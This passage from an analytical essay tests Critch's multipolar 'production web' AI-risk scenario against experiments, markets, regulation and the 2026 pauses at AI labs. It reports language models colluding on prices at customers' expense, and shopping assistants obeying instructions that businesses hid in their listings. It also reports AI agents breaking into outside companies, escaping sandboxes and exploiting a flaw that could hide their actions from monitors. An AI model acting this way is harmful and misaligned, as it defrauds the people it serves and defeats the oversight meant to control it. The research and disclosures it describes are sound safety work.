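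When Bichler and colleagues mixed different arrangements, one model sometimes kept its price high while the other repeatedly undercut it slightly. The first then briefly lowered its price to win some customers before raising it again. Both prices usually stayed above cost. Because the models never settled on a fixed price, an inspector looking for two identical prices could miss the pattern. Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditors must examine the whole arrangement, not just the model and its instructions.

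These studies show that language models can keep prices high in small markets with few sellers, but not how often this happens in real markets, where new firms can enter, customers can delay a purchase, and antitrust authorities have already taken action over pricing software.

### Why collusion cuts both ways

Colluding sellers face much the same dilemma about cutting prices as Critch's boards face about dropping check-ins. If AI systems can avoid undercutting one another without communicating, perhaps they could also keep their firms' check-ins.

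The number of firms matters. Suppose $n$ identical sellers share a market equally at a high price. A seller that undercuts the others takes the whole profit for one round, after which the price falls to cost for good. If $\delta$ is again the weight a seller gives to the next round's profit, undercutting does not pay as long as

$$\frac{1}{n(1-\delta)} \geq 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta \geq 1 - \frac{1}{n}.$$

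With two sellers, $\delta$ has to be at least 0.5, the same condition as for keeping check-ins in the earlier two-firm game. With a hundred sellers, it has to be at least 0.99. This threshold is easier to meet when rounds are short. A firm that discounts the future by 10 per cent a year has a $\delta$ of about 0.9997 from one day to the next. If firms see one another's prices every day and can react the next morning, more than 3,000 of them could in principle keep prices high.

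Faster decisions can therefore make agreements easier to sustain, although in Critch's story speed mostly undermines them. But the formula shows only that cooperation is possible. Bichler and colleagues point out that this kind of theory allows both low and high prices and can't be used to predict which the sellers will reach. Actual agreements may also be fragile. In the simulated vending competition of August 2026, AI systems colluded and then broke their deals.

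High prices also weaken the competitive pressure that Critch's argument depends on. Suppose steel costs 100 dollars a ton to make and competition holds the price at 101. A firm that spends 3 dollars a ton on human review loses 2 dollars a ton and eventually closes. If collusion raises the price to 120, the same firm makes 17 dollars a ton and can keep its reviewers for as long as its owners want them. It would earn 3 dollars a ton more without them, so it still has a reason to drop them, but it doesn't have to do so to survive.

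This relief may be smaller than it appears from the numbers, because firms that stop competing on price often compete on something else. Before 1978, the US government controlled airline fares, and airlines competed for passengers with more frequent flights and better meals. AI-run steelmakers that all charged 120 dollars might compete on how quickly they answered and delivered, and that kind of competition pushes people out in Critch's story.

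The pricing results can also be read as a warning, because the models cooperated with one another at their customers' expense, and firms could use the same ability to resist regulation. A price is also the kind of simple aim that Critch expects firms to agree on, since it is a single number that every seller can see, whereas check-ins are private.

The difference between Bichler and colleagues' two arrangements suggests a possible remedy. Prices stayed high between models that saw the full record of each other's prices, so firms might find it easier to keep their check-ins if a regulator published a record of every firm's. But the two arrangements differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show that prices stayed high because the models saw each other's prices.

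### Do AI buyers prefer AI sellers?

In Critch and Russell's account, automated firms trade with one another because they are fast. A built-in preference for other AI systems could have the same effect. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested for such a preference by asking language models to choose between a person's description of an item and a model's description of the same item. The items were 109 products from a shopping site, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. One of the researchers, Jan Kulveit, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

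When GPT-4 had written the product description, the models chose it 89 per cent of the time and human judges 36 per cent. The gap was smaller for papers (78 against 61 per cent) and films (70 against 58 per cent), and it disappeared for films when the older GPT-3.5 had written the description. Laurito and colleagues included human judges to check whether the model-written text was simply better, in which case people should have preferred it too.

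But the study had only 13 human judges, six for each type of item, and they were hired assistants rather than real shoppers. The models were also fairly old by the time the study came out. Żatuchin reanalyzed the data in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) and found that in a typical run, the order of the two texts alone decided the model's choice on about 40 per cent of items. Because Laurito and colleagues had shown every pair in both orders, this effect made the models' preference look weaker than it was.

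Żatuchin mainly tested whether each model favors its own writing, and found no clear sign that it does. Models chose their own text about 2 percentage points more often than the other results would predict. That difference could easily be chance, and the study would probably have detected an effect of 3.4 points or more. Every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77 and 95 per cent of the time.

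If models strongly preferred their own writing, AI-run firms might split into separate groups, each using software from one developer. A shared taste makes a single large network easier to imagine. Models from different developers also often make the same mistakes. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* describes a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. This similarity makes rival AI systems weaker checks on one another. It might also help them predict one another's moves, which would make it easier to fix prices and keep an agreement about check-ins.

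Still, the bias depends on who wrote the offer, not who runs the firm. A human-run mining company can have a chatbot write its quotes for a few cents, which largely removes the disadvantage. Laurito and colleagues worry about people who can't afford the best models, and about a future in which only AI-run firms have access to them. In that future, the preference could gradually separate AI-run firms from everyone else. As long as anyone can buy access, the preference gives a company a reason to use AI for its writing but not to replace its managers.

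Competition should also weaken the bias over time. A steelmaker that rejects the cheapest ore because of the supplier's prose pays more than its rivals. The economist Gary Becker argued that under perfect competition, employers who discriminate eventually lose out for the same reason. Laurito and colleagues respond that discrimination can last in later models, which allow for market friction and imperfect decisions.

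### A market of buyers and sellers

A simulated market can show whether speed matters more than writing style. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at Microsoft, in which AI assistants shop for customers and other AI systems represent businesses. In the larger version, 100 customers deal with 300 restaurants or building contractors. If a customer wants a particular dish and outdoor seating, the assistant searches for restaurants, asks them questions, receives offers and pays for one.

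Bansal and colleagues score each purchase by what the customer gets out of it:

$$\text{benefit} = \text{value} \times \text{fit} - \text{price}.$$

Fit is 1 if the restaurant meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and the value is twice the average price of the order. If a dish usually costs 11 dollars, a customer who requires outdoor seating gains 12 dollars by buying it for 10 dollars at a restaurant that has it, and loses 10 dollars at one that doesn't.

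When the search tool gave the assistants the three best matches, two of the models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, came close to the highest total benefit possible. The assistants learned about prices and amenities by asking the businesses' AI systems, which few human customers would do when ordering a meal. This is good evidence that AI systems trading with one another can benefit the people they represent, at least when finding the right partner is easy.

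Outcomes were worse when the search tool was less helpful or offered more choice. When the tool returned 100 results instead of three, the total benefit to customers in the larger restaurant market fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 had very little time to reason, which probably worsened its performance. Most of the models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could choose from.

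The assistants usually took the first offer they received, which is the most important result for Critch's story. They accepted it 60 to 100 per cent of the time and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Even GPT-4.1, the model that compared offers most, chose the first contractor to reply 60 per cent of the time and the third 13 per cent. A supplier whose staff take four hours to prepare a quote would almost never win an order from such buyers if any of its rivals were automated.

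This supports the claim that automated firms drift towards fast partners, even if speed is worth nothing to the buyer. That also makes the effect easier to remove, because an owner could tell the assistant to collect quotes until five o'clock and then choose the best one, as many companies already do when they invite bids. Suppose a steelmaker buys 10 million dollars of ore a year and pays 5 per cent too much because its software accepts the first quote. Waiting a day would save it 500,000 dollars a year, and a competitor that waited would have lower costs. Competition here would push firms towards considering slower suppliers. It would favor fast suppliers only where the delay cost more than the better offer saved.

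Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses cheat by inventing awards and reviews, spreading rumors about food poisoning at rival restaurants, or hiding instructions to the assistant in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this. GPT-4o and two smaller models were much more vulnerable, and hidden instructions often led them to send every payment to the cheating business. El and Zou point out that sellers may in future train their models to persuade AI buyers rather than people. The simulated customers in El and Zou's study would then be quite realistic, and sellers would have a reason to look for tricks that work on AI buyers.

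The market has no human-run businesses, so it can't show directly that AI buyers would abandon them. The customers and restaurants are fictional, and nobody learns from one purchase to the next. A real restaurant that made up its awards would get complaints, and a real owner would eventually notice an assistant that kept overpaying. These corrections might take much longer in an industry where few people examined the purchases.

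### An experiment that would separate the two sides

None of these experiments lets AI managers choose between speed and the control their owners want to keep, the choice Critch's argument depends on. A test could offer that choice in a market of, say, twenty AI-run firms with real people on their boards. Each board would state in advance how much profit it would give up to keep its check-ins, and part of its pay would depend on keeping them. Real customers would buy from the firms repeatedly and could return what they bought. The managers could exchange messages and propose agreements.

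The researchers would run many such markets, randomly varying whether the firms could see one another's check-ins and whether their agreements were binding. They would then compare the changes in prices with the changes in check-ins.

If the managers kept prices high but let the check-ins disappear, even when the boards would have paid to keep them and binding agreements were available, that would be strong evidence for the bargaining failure Critch describes. If the managers instead explained the problem to their boards and arranged joint restraint, as Kosoy and others expect of loyal AI systems, the objection to his story would become much stronger. If check-ins survived only under binding agreements, even loyal managers would need a government or some other outside authority to enforce them.

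The same markets could test the preference for automated partners. Each firm would receive quotes from human-run and AI-run suppliers, and researchers would vary the price, wording and delay separately. To remove differences in style and speed, they could have one model rewrite every quote and then deliver all the quotes at the end of the day. If the firms then chose human-run suppliers whenever these were cheaper, the preference would come from speed or style, and a rule about how firms collect bids could largely remove it. If the firms still paid more to deal with other AI-run firms, such a rule would not be enough.

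The number of rounds would matter as much as the number of markets. A manager might keep its check-ins for the first fifty rounds and drop them once a rival took the lead, so a short trial could support the wrong conclusion. The researchers should also use models from several developers, because copies of one model may coordinate more easily than real competitors would.

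## How governments and companies have responded so far

People have argued about whether institutions would adapt in time largely using invented figures, such as seven years to agree on a law and enforce it. Regulators, courts and companies have now dealt with enough automated businesses and races to loosen rules to provide some real figures.

### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account by the US regulators of shares and futures, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The company set the program to sell an amount equal to 9 per cent of the previous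 minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

This rule could feed on itself. According to the official report, fast automated traders bought contracts and passed many of them back and forth, which raised the volume and so made the program sell faster. As a rough model, suppose each contract the program sells leads to $m$ further trades among other firms, and let $B$ be the volume from everything else. The volume $V$ then changes from one minute to the next by

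$$V_{t+1} = B + 0.09\,(1+m)\,V_t.$$

If $m$ is 5, the volume settles at about 2.2 times $B$, and the program sells about twice as fast as it would if $m$ were zero. If $m$ is above about 10, the volume grows without limit.

By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and offers to buy had fallen below 1 per cent of their morning level. Software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices stabilized when trading resumed. An existing automatic rule had stopped the fall in futures before any official could have worked out what was happening.

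Many individual shares kept falling for several more minutes. In *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*, the SEC's chair, Schapiro (2010), told the Senate that one share worth more than $40 had briefly traded at a penny. After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel the trades at the most absurd prices, in 326 securities.

Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fastest traders behaved during the crash much as they had on the three days before it. They and the other firms that stand between buyers and sellers never held more than about 6,000 contracts in total, far too few to absorb the 75,000 for sale. This fits Critch's view that ordinary behavior by many firms can add up to a disaster. But particular firms and people were more to blame than Critch and Russell's summary suggests. The official account begins with one company's crude program, and in 2015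 US prosecutors also charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, who later pleaded guilty to placing orders he meant to cancel.

It also contained a small version of the pressure on Critch's boards. When a share's price fell quickly, the New York Stock Exchange switched from automatic trading to a slower auction so that a human dealer could look for buyers. Schapiro reported that some people thought orders had simply moved to exchanges still trading at full speed, while others thought the delay had attracted buyers.

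A common rule removes that problem, because orders can't move to a faster exchange if every exchange has to stop. On 10 June, 35 days after the crash, the SEC (2010) approved a rule, proposed by the exchanges themselves, that paused trading for five minutes across all US exchanges whenever a share in the S&P 500 moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. CME Group (2010), which runs the Chicago exchange, went further and urged regulators to require uniform price limits and automatic pauses on every market. It already had such a pause, so most of the cost would have fallen on its rivals. Even so, unlike the boards in Critch's story, these competitors asked for a joint restraint and got it within weeks, helped by a regulator with authority over all of them.

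The next steps took much longer. *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Plan and Circuit Breakers Approved* (Nazareth, Citera and colleagues, 2012) describes a more refined system of price limits that the SEC approved in May 2012 and scheduled to start in February 2013.

Regulators also wanted to see who was trading what. Their existing records came from many incompatible systems, and combining them was slow and prone to error. The SEC proposed a single record of every order, the Consolidated Audit Trail, 20 days after the crash, so it had probably begun drafting the proposal before the crash. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the agency adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan in 2016, and the exchanges reported the system complete in July 2024. SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, says the whole effort took almost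 14 years.

The system's designers expected about 15 trillion records a year, but with the growth of automated trading it took in 154 trillion in 2024. Its budget for 2025 was $248 million, more than four times the original estimate. The SEC has since let the exchanges remove names and addresses, so officials must use an older system to find out who is behind a trade. In March 2026, the SEC also approved deleting older data to save money, according to Markets Media's *SEC Deletes CAT Data Older than Three Years* (2026), and a month later it put the whole system under review.

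To track a production web's dealings, a regulator would have to build something similar for a much larger part of the economy, and some firms might not cooperate. The fast part of the response to the flash crash is less encouraging as a precedent, because everyone could see within minutes that a $40 share should not cost a penny, and exchanges make their money from prices that people trust. In Critch's story, by contrast, the firms make their customers richer for years before the harm appears.

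### A floor under corporate taxes

Governments that loosen their rules to attract companies face the same dilemma as the boards, but have no regulator above them. The history of corporate tax is the best evidence of whether they can escape it. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, warned about harmful tax competition in 1998. Over the next two decades, the average corporate tax rate around the world fell from about 28 to 21 per cent. In October 2021, more than 130 countries agreed that large multinationals should pay at least 15 per cent wherever they operate.

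The global minimum tax agreement removes the reward for undercutting other countries' tax rates. Suppose a company earns $1 billion in a country that taxes it at 5 per cent, and so pays $50 million there. The company's home country can now collect the further $100 million needed to reach the 15 per cent minimum. If it doesn't, other countries where the company does business can. The low-tax country might as well charge the $100 million itself, since the company has to pay it anyway. Mondaq's *The Side-by-side Package And The Global Minimum Tax* notes that the OECD considers the last of these rules crucial because it gives countries a reason to join. This design is much stronger than a promise because a country that stays out loses its advantage.

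The United States objected to this rule because it let other countries tax the American profits of American companies. President Trump withdrew from the project on his first day in office in January 2025. In May, Congress proposed extra taxes on investors and companies from countries that applied the rule. The G7 group of large economies conceded in June, and Congress dropped its proposal. Bloomberg Government's *Countries Carve Out US Business From Global Minimum Tax* reports that more than 145 countries then accepted a package, published in January 2026, that exempts companies with an American parent from the two rules that let foreign governments collect the difference. These companies still owe any top-up tax that a country charges on profits earned within its borders.

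Opinions differ on how much of the global minimum tax is left. Sarson (2026), in *Global minimum tax holds despite Trump’s exemption*, lists several ways the deal on the American exemption could have ended the tax and finds that none of them has happened so far. The tax's main supporters did not leave, and the new rules give other large economies little room to demand a similar exemption. Milin and Georges, in *The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, also prefer the result to a complete collapse, but call it fragmented and flawed.

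In the example, if the company is American, the low-tax country can now abolish its top-up tax, and no foreign government may collect the $100 million in its place. The old incentive has returned for American companies, though any US tax on their foreign profits limits it. Other governments warned during the negotiations that the exemption would put them at a competitive disadvantage.

This case gives mixed support to Shulman's hope that a few large states could restrain everybody else. The countries agreed on a minimum tax rate and have mostly kept to it. But the United States, the largest economy, used its strength to get its own companies exempted, and the other G7 members conceded in less than six months. A rule requiring people to approve the decisions of AI-run firms would also be harder to enforce than a tax rate.

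The tax was also slow. The consultancy Grant Thornton notes that the first returns, for 2024, were due from June 2026, almost five years after the agreement and 28 years after the OECD's warning.

### Software that sets rents

Language models can keep prices high in experiments, and simpler pricing software has already become a legal issue in the United States. RealPage, a Texas company, recommends rents to landlords. Its software used private lease data from competing landlords, so it could help them keep rents high without meeting. In December 2024, White House economists estimated that affected tenants were paying about $70 a month more as a result.

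The news organization ProPublica described the practice in October 2022. The Department of Justice and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024, and the company agreed to a proposed settlement in November 2025. It admitted no wrongdoing and paid no fine, but it accepted a monitor and agreed to train its software only on private data that is at least a year old. San Francisco banned such software in 2024, and New York State followed in October 2025.

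The response was fairly quick by antitrust standards, and it required no new theory of harm, because tenants were paying more. Prosecutors also had a company to sue and evidence that rivals were pooling secrets. They would have neither if two pricing programs settled on high prices after watching each other's public offers. Federal law generally forbids agreements between competitors, but it is much less clear that it forbids software from adapting to a rival. In August 2025, a federal appeals court rejected a case against Las Vegas hotels that had bought the same pricing software, because buying it did not amount to an agreement to restrain competition.

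RealPage's customers also did not want to be protected from competition. The software benefited landlords as a group, so the pressure for change came from tenants, reporters and prosecutors. The two-firm game would suggest this outcome when boards care only about profit.

### Companies without people in charge

In version 1d of Critch's story, decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) take over. American courts have so far handled real DAOs by looking for the people behind them.

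In the best-known case, the founders of a trading service handed control of it to a body called Ooki DAO in August 2021. According to the CFTC, they hoped this would put the service beyond regulators' reach. The CFTC sued the DAO anyway and delivered the legal papers through the chat box on its website. Nobody defended the DAO in court. In June 2023, a federal judge ruled that a DAO can be sued like any other association, ordered it to pay about $644,000 and told it to close its website. The founders had settled separately for $250,000, in an order that treated them as personally responsible for the DAO's violations because they had voted in its decisions.

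In two other cases, *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023) and *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), judges in California let investors' lawsuits proceed against people and companies that held a DAO's voting tokens. They accepted that a DAO might be a general partnership, in which each partner can be liable for all of the partnership's debts. These were early rulings, and neither found that a member had to pay. They still give anyone who votes in a DAO a strong reason to care what its program does.

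That reason disappears if the organization has no members. Shawn Bayern, a law professor in Florida, described in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) how somebody might create a company with none:

1. A person sets up a limited liability company and becomes its only member.
2. She writes an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a certain program decides.
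3. She resigns, and the company carries on under the agreement.

A court might not accept this. Many states follow a model law under which such a company dissolves after 90 days without a member. Two companies that owned each other might get around that rule, since each would have a member, but a judge could well treat the arrangement as a sham. Removing all the people from an ordinary corporation is harder. Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, requires every director to be a human being.

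A law can require a human director without making the director do anything. One person could sit on the boards of a thousand AI-run firms and sign whatever their software produced. Each firm would have a human director whom prosecutors could charge, but nobody would be supervising it.

Some state laws make room for companies run by software, while others limit the legal status of AI. Wyoming let decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) register as companies in 2021, and its law allows a program to manage one as long as the program can be updated. Tennessee and Utah passed their own DAO laws within two years. Idaho and Utah have barred AI systems from becoming legal persons, and a bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also stop them from serving as company directors. Denying personhood to software does little to prevent Bayern's scheme, because the legal person in it is the company.

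Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, argued in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that competition between states would make ownerless companies hard to prevent. States earn fees from registering companies, and a company registered in one state can do business in all the others. The spread of DAO laws gives his argument some support, as does the US Treasury's decision in March 2025 to stop requiring American companies to report the people who own or control them. Banks still have to identify a person behind most companies that open an account, and for now this requirement is probably a bigger obstacle to an ownerless company than company law.

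### Pauses in 2026

Several times in 2026, AI companies stopped work that they could have continued, which a simple reading of the competition argument would rule out.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the response OpenAI announced on 18 August. It had stopped reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and it was holding back its largest planned run. It also began to monitor far more of what its models do. When software flags a possible breach of an important limit, OpenAI expects staff to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

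This monitoring is similar to the exchanges' automatic pause, and it is one of the few kinds of AI oversight with a published estimate of how much computing it adds. OpenAI puts the increase at 20 per cent of the computing being monitored. If that is half of a company's computing, the total rises by 10 per cent. A rival that skipped the monitoring would have a real cost advantage, but it would be much smaller than the hundredfold speed advantage over a company whose software has to wait for a board.

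A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its own secure environments. They escaped several times through previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before resuming training.

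According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the research groups METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that could have let AI agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the groups that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs and could not confirm that they worked.

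Anthropic also stopped some of its work. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organizations during badly configured tests dating back to April. At the end of August, it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

These pauses were short, bound only the companies that made them, and ended when those companies chose. In the two-firm game, a firm that gives up a payoff for a couple of weeks loses very little, and these firms had strong private reasons to act, since a company whose agents attack other businesses can expect lawsuits. The title of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* refers to the competitive risk, although Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that his company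 had also delayed a model over safety. The pauses are good evidence that competition does not force AI companies to ignore an obvious accident, but weak evidence about whether a firm would accept a restraint that made it lose its place in the market.

In February, Anthropic changed its policy of pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped this promise and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company founded to put safety first had openly made its restraint depend on what its rivals do. A supporter of the change could compare it with tit for tat, since a firm that holds back only when it has a significant lead is at least not exploiting anybody. But if every firm adopts the same condition, none of them will pause in a close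 race.

### New powers and delayed duties

Rules that bind every competitor would solve this problem, and the European Union has the most ambitious ones. Its rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, apply to anyone who sells in Europe. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce them. It can demand documents, test a model and order a company to withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue.

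Most of the Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to begin on the same day. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before that deadline, and postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Officials pointed out that the technical standards were not ready, and they also presented the change as a way to make European companies more competitive. The postponed duties are closer to the production web than the rules on models are, because they govern what firms do with AI.

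Among American states, Illinois has passed an audit law for AI, and Texas has paused grid approvals for data centers. An audit helps only if the auditor can understand the records, but a data center needs electricity however opaque its software is. The Texas pause shows a government controlling a physical input that AI-run firms would also need. It shows little about whether that control would last, because a company that can't connect in Texas may be able to build in another state. The harm that each measure addresses is hard to date, so neither gives a precise figure for the lag between a harm and the government's response.

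The federal government has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord at the White House. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The Associated Press describes the accord as self-policing in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Nobody can enforce it in court. Each company can still gain by breaking its promise, as in the single-round game, although the outside auditors could expose cheating if they publish what they find.

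The same week, Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", although several of the executives who stood beside him had publicly asked for a slower pace. His refusal matters for Shulman's argument, which relies on leaders listening to warnings that competition endangers them. A president who expects China to keep going has the same reason to refuse to slow down as a board that expects its rivals to drop their check-ins.

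### How the lags compare

Each lag in the table runs from the first clear harm or public warning. The start dates are partly a matter of judgment, especially for the minimum tax and the European rules.

| Response | Counted from | Lag | Whom it bound | What competition did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses in single shares | Flash crash | 35 days | All US exchanges | Made a common rule necessary |
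| Refined price limits | Flash crash | 25 months to approval | All US exchanges | Same |
| Consolidated Audit Trail | Flash crash | 14 years | Exchanges and brokers | Spread trading over many venues, which made records harder to combine |
| Global minimum tax | OECD warning of 1998 | 23 years to agreement, 28 to first returns | Large multinationals, with US groups partly exempt from 2026 | Caused the harm and weakened the remedy |
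| RealPage settlement | ProPublica's report | 37 months | RealPage | Landlords gained by avoiding it |
| Ooki DAO judgment | Handover to the DAO | 22 months | The DAO | No clear role |
| EU powers over general-purpose models | Launch of ChatGPT | 44 months | All who sell such models in the EU | Helped to delay the high-risk duties |
| OpenAI's August announcement | Attack on Hugging Face | 5 weeks | OpenAI | Did not prevent a short pause |
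| OpenAI's September pause | Model's access to the internet | About a day | OpenAI | Same |
| Anthropic's August announcement | First break-in, in April | 4 to 5 months | Anthropic | Same |

In the earlier example, where AI-run firms' share of output doubles every two years, people who notice a problem when the share is 8 per cent have 5.3 years to act. Most of these responses would have come in time, but the audit trail and the minimum tax would have been far too late. Those two most resemble what a production web would require, which is a way to see the dealings of thousands of firms and an agreement among countries that gain by breaking it. If the share doubled every year, people would have 2.6 years, and the European powers and the RealPage settlement would also be too late.

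The table also makes institutions look quicker to respond than they are, because it leaves out harms that nobody has responded to, which have no lag to measure. A similar list made in 1990 might have omitted climate change but included the international ban on ozone-damaging chemicals, which governments agreed to within about two years of the ozone hole's discovery.

Every organization in the table needed something that a government could withhold. Exchanges need a license, RealPage needs landlords who can rent to tenants, multinationals need customers, and OpenAI needs businesses that trust it. Even Ooki DAO had founders with bank accounts. A firm in a closed loop would need none of these. No court has had to enforce an order against a company whose owners, workers and customers were all machines, and the fast responses in the table don't show how well enforcement would work.

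A first test could come well before AI-run companies form a self-sufficient production loop, if a court ordered one without an active human owner to stop a profitable business. The court would have to find the company's accounts and servers and gain control of its software. If it did so within a few months, the lack of an owner would appear to hinder enforcement but not prevent it.

An economic boom would be a harder test of adaptive capacity. Suppose a group of AI-run mining and construction firms sells mostly to one another, and prices are falling. A large country orders the firms to restore human approval of major decisions, while a neighboring country offers to let them operate without it. If the firms complied and few had moved to the neighbor five years later, that would be stronger evidence of adaptive capacity than anything on record. If the large country exempted its own firms within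 six months, that would be evidence against it.

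## How much a specific story can tell us

A scenario isn't likely just because it is easy to picture. This applies to countries competing for AI-run firms during a boom, and to the production web as a whole. Shops, simulated markets and court cases provide evidence about single steps, but nobody has seen the steps happen in sequence. Readers therefore have to judge the complete scenario partly by how convincing it sounds, and people make a predictable error when they do this.

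### More detail, less probability

According to the conjunction rule, two things can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) \leq P(B).$$

Every case in which a firm automates and then moves abroad is also a case in which it automates.

In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported that people often break this rule. They had questioned 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would suspend relations that year. The second event is a special case of the first, but its average estimate was 0.47 per cent, against 0.14 per cent for the first.

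The invasion makes the story more convincing by giving a reason for the break. Tversky and Kahneman found that an added cause tends to have this effect when it explains the outcome well, seems fairly likely in itself, and wouldn't have occurred to people unprompted. Critch's story contains several such causes. Few readers would guess that AI-run firms might trade mainly with one another, but it seems almost obvious once they learn that such firms reply in minutes. This explanation may well be right, but it would make the story more persuasive even if it were wrong.

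This weakens an argument in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Critch writes that readers who find his stories "not-too-hard to envision" probably do so because the market forces behind them seem fairly realistic. But the stories might also be easy to envision because he supplies a cause for nearly every event.

*Conjunction Fallacy*, an online essay about the same experiments, invites readers to ask how many details their favorite futurist adds to a prediction. Counting details is a little crude, because only the details that the conclusion needs make it less probable. The conclusion doesn't depend on the currency being called GasCoin, for example.

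Estimating the parts of a story separately helps people judge how likely the whole story is. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure can't be higher than the first, but 65 per cent of the students made it higher. Only 31 per cent did so when they were also asked, before the combined question, what percentage of the men were over 55.

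### Multiplying the seven claims

The production web depends on a chain of seven claims, which runs from AI that can manage companies to firms that use up what people live on. Let $p_k$ be the probability of claim $k$ if all the earlier claims have come true. The probability of the whole chain is then

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_7.$$

| Probability of each claim, given the earlier ones | First six claims (people lose control) | All seven (deprivation or extinction) |
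|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | 4.7 per cent | 2.8 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 26 per cent | 21 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 74 per cent | 70 per cent |

If every claim has an 80 per cent chance of being true, the odds are still nearly four to one against the complete story, but at 95 per cent each the complete story is more likely than not. Someone holding either view would call each step likely, and the evidence so far is not precise enough for us to choose between the two figures.

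People can also get the answer wrong by forgetting that each figure assumes the earlier claims. Imagine a reader who doesn't know whether AI will become extremely capable. If it does, she gives each claim 95 per cent, and if it doesn't, 65 per cent. She considers both cases equally likely, so any single claim gets 80 per cent on average. The chance of all seven is higher than 21 per cent, however:

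$$\frac{0.95^7 + 0.65^7}{2} \approx 37 \text{ per cent}.$$

Each claim that comes true is evidence that AI is extremely capable, which makes the next claim more likely. After six have come true, she should give the seventh a probability of 92 per cent. Anyone who gives every claim 80 per cent, without assuming the earlier ones have come true, will underestimate the probability of the whole scenario.

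The number of steps is also a choice. A sceptic could split each claim into two, give all fourteen parts a probability of 80 per cent and arrive at 4 per cent, even though the story is the same. To keep the original estimate, each part would need about 89 per cent.

The hopeful story also requires several steps: people must detect a harm, agree on a response and enforce it. If each step has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have, the chance that all three succeed is only 51 per cent. Breaking only the story one already doubts into steps will make it look less likely than its rival.

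The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied this method to a different danger, AI systems that seek power for themselves, and put the risk at more than 10 per cent. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, an online Q&A, notes that reviewers who used the same steps reached different figures. The method can show where people disagree, but they have to estimate the probabilities themselves.

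### Several routes to the same ending

Multiplying the probabilities of a scenario's steps makes it look too unlikely if a step can happen in more than one way. Critch's defense relies on this point. Proving that digital currencies will never replace banks would refute part of version 1a but not 1c, in which some banks automate. Critch writes that it doesn't matter how or when banks and governments fall behind, as long as they eventually do.

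The fifth claim shows how much this can help. Boards, courts and governments might lose the power to object because they can't follow what the firms do, because they can't prove harm, or because they fear losing the firms to other countries. With invented chances of 40, 30 and 50 per cent, and if the three are independent, at least one of them happens with a probability of

$$1 - (0.6 \times 0.7 \times 0.5) = 79 \text{ per cent}.$$

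No single route is more likely than not, but together they make the claim about 80 per cent likely. If a critic showed that firms would never move abroad, the claim's probability would fall to 58 per cent. If the other six claims are each 80 per cent likely, the probability that all seven are true would fall from about 21 to 15 per cent.

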